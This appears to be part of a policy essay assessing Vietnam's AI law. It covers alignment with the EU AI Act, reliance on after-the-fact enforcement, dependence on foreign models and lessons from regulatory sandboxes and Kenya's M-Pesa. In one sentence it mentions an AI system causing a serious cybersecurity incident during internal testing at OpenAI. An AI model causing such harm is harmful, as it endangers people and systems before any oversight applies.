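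A very different law might not have served Vietnam well. Companies that want a share of the $5 billion in planned exports must follow the EU Act when they sell in Europe, and an unrelated set of Vietnamese rules would make them do the paperwork twice. The implementing decree seems designed to avoid this, since it accepts equivalent international technical documentation (Tilleke & Gibbins). The national business chamber praised the draft's alignment with international standards but also asked the drafters to keep distinctly Vietnamese features (VietNamNet).

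Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the assembly's science committee, said that managing AI and promoting it are not opposing goals, and proposed that the law use the word "harmonizing" instead of "balancing", according to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If she is right, a country's lower income is not in itself a reason to protect people less, though it may be a reason to choose cheaper protections.

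### Who protects users?

Light rules before an AI system's release depend on strong checks afterwards. Ho Quoc Dung, a deputy prime minister, told the assembly on 12 November 2026 that the government was moving from advance checks to later ones (Tạ (2026), in *Phó Thủ tướng Hồ Quốc Dũng*). This shift puts the burden on inspectors and courts, where Vietnam may be least prepared. UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) reports that the public sector has few AI experts and relies heavily on private companies.

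The ministry launched the national AI portal, its filing system, on 28 August 2026, the day it announced the strategy and about two months after the deadline for notices about existing systems. This early delay suggests that the ministry may also find it hard to spot false classifications.

Supporters can reply that prior approval would need even more experts, because officials would have to examine every system, not just the suspicious ones. That is persuasive for office software, where users soon notice a bad product and can stop using it. It is less persuasive for hiring algorithms, because an applicant who is wrongly rejected may never learn that AI was involved, and so may never make the complaint that would prompt an inspection.

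Officials have also supported stricter rules when they see a specific harm. On the same day in November, the science minister, Vu Hai Quan, insisted on labels for AI-made content to help prevent fraud (Nam Anh, *Bắt buộc dán nhãn nội dung do AI tạo ra*, 2026). He also agreed with banning young pupils from using AI (VOV, *Bộ trưởng KH&CN*, 2026), which goes well beyond light-touch regulation.

### Dependence on foreign AI

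Ho Quoc Dung also told the assembly that Vietnam needs its own AI products so that it doesn't depend on platforms that are hard to control. Lighter rules would do little to help it build them, because training a leading model takes chips, data and specialists, and Vietnam would be short of all three even without an AI law.

The government is responding with public investment and open-source models. The science ministry plans a $300 million supercomputing centre over three years, including $100 million in 2026, and "AI vouchers" to help small firms buy AI services (VJST). Open-source models protect Vietnamese companies against a foreign supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its service, because they can keep running the copies they have. But they still rely on the foreign developer's choices about training and safety, and usually on foreign chips.

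This makes the missing rules on general-purpose models harder to defend. Hai's committee had asked for provisions on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It had also asked for provisions on internal testing, because a system can cause a serious cybersecurity incident before anyone sells it, as one did at OpenAI in July. Vietnam could reasonably answer that it has little power over a laboratory in California and benefits from the testing that others require. But its safety then depends partly on the larger powers whose regimes it has chosen not to copy.

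Tran Tho Dat's growth scenarios vary the speed of AI adoption but not the strictness of regulation, so they don't show how much of the potential gain from AI Vietnam would lose under European rules. Nguyen Dinh Truc, who directs an economic research institute, says companies gain little from AI unless they reorganise their work around it and have reliable data and people able to check the results (Viet Nam News). For many firms, meeting these conditions may be a bigger obstacle than the law.

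### Evidence from sandboxes and other developing economies

Britain opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and it is the subject of the best-known study of whether sandboxes help firms. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares the funding of firms that entered with that of similar firms that did not. It also compares early entrants with later ones, which helps to account for the fact that a regulator may pick the most promising applicants. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. Cornelli and colleagues attribute this partly to lower regulatory uncertainty and partly to the information that acceptance gives investors.

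These results support supervised testing, but they may not carry over to Vietnam. Acceptance by the British regulator is informative because investors trust its judgement, and London has plenty of investors. A Vietnamese province approving its first AI trial would send a weaker signal, at least at first. The study also measured only funding, not whether customers were safer.

Research on poorer countries is more cautious about sandboxes. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by a United Nations working group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, concluded that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for widening access to finance. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and admit few firms, so a regulator with few staff may do more by issuing clear guidance to all firms.

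Kenya is the most encouraging case. In 2007 its central bank let the telephone company Safaricom launch M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, under supervision and before the country had a law on mobile payments. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) compared households by how much their access to M-Pesa agents had grown, and estimated that the service lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of poverty. The central bank did not need a formal sandbox to permit one product and watch it closely. But the main danger, that customers would lose their money, was fairly clear, and Safaricom had to keep that money in bank accounts held in trust. Few AI products have a single main risk that a regulator can contain so simply.

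India and Brazil, two other large developing economies, are taking different approaches to regulating AI. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws, while Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with risk tiers and fines of up to 2% of revenue. Both countries have many small firms, scarce expertise and a heavy reliance on foreign models, so those conditions alone do not determine how strict the rules should be.
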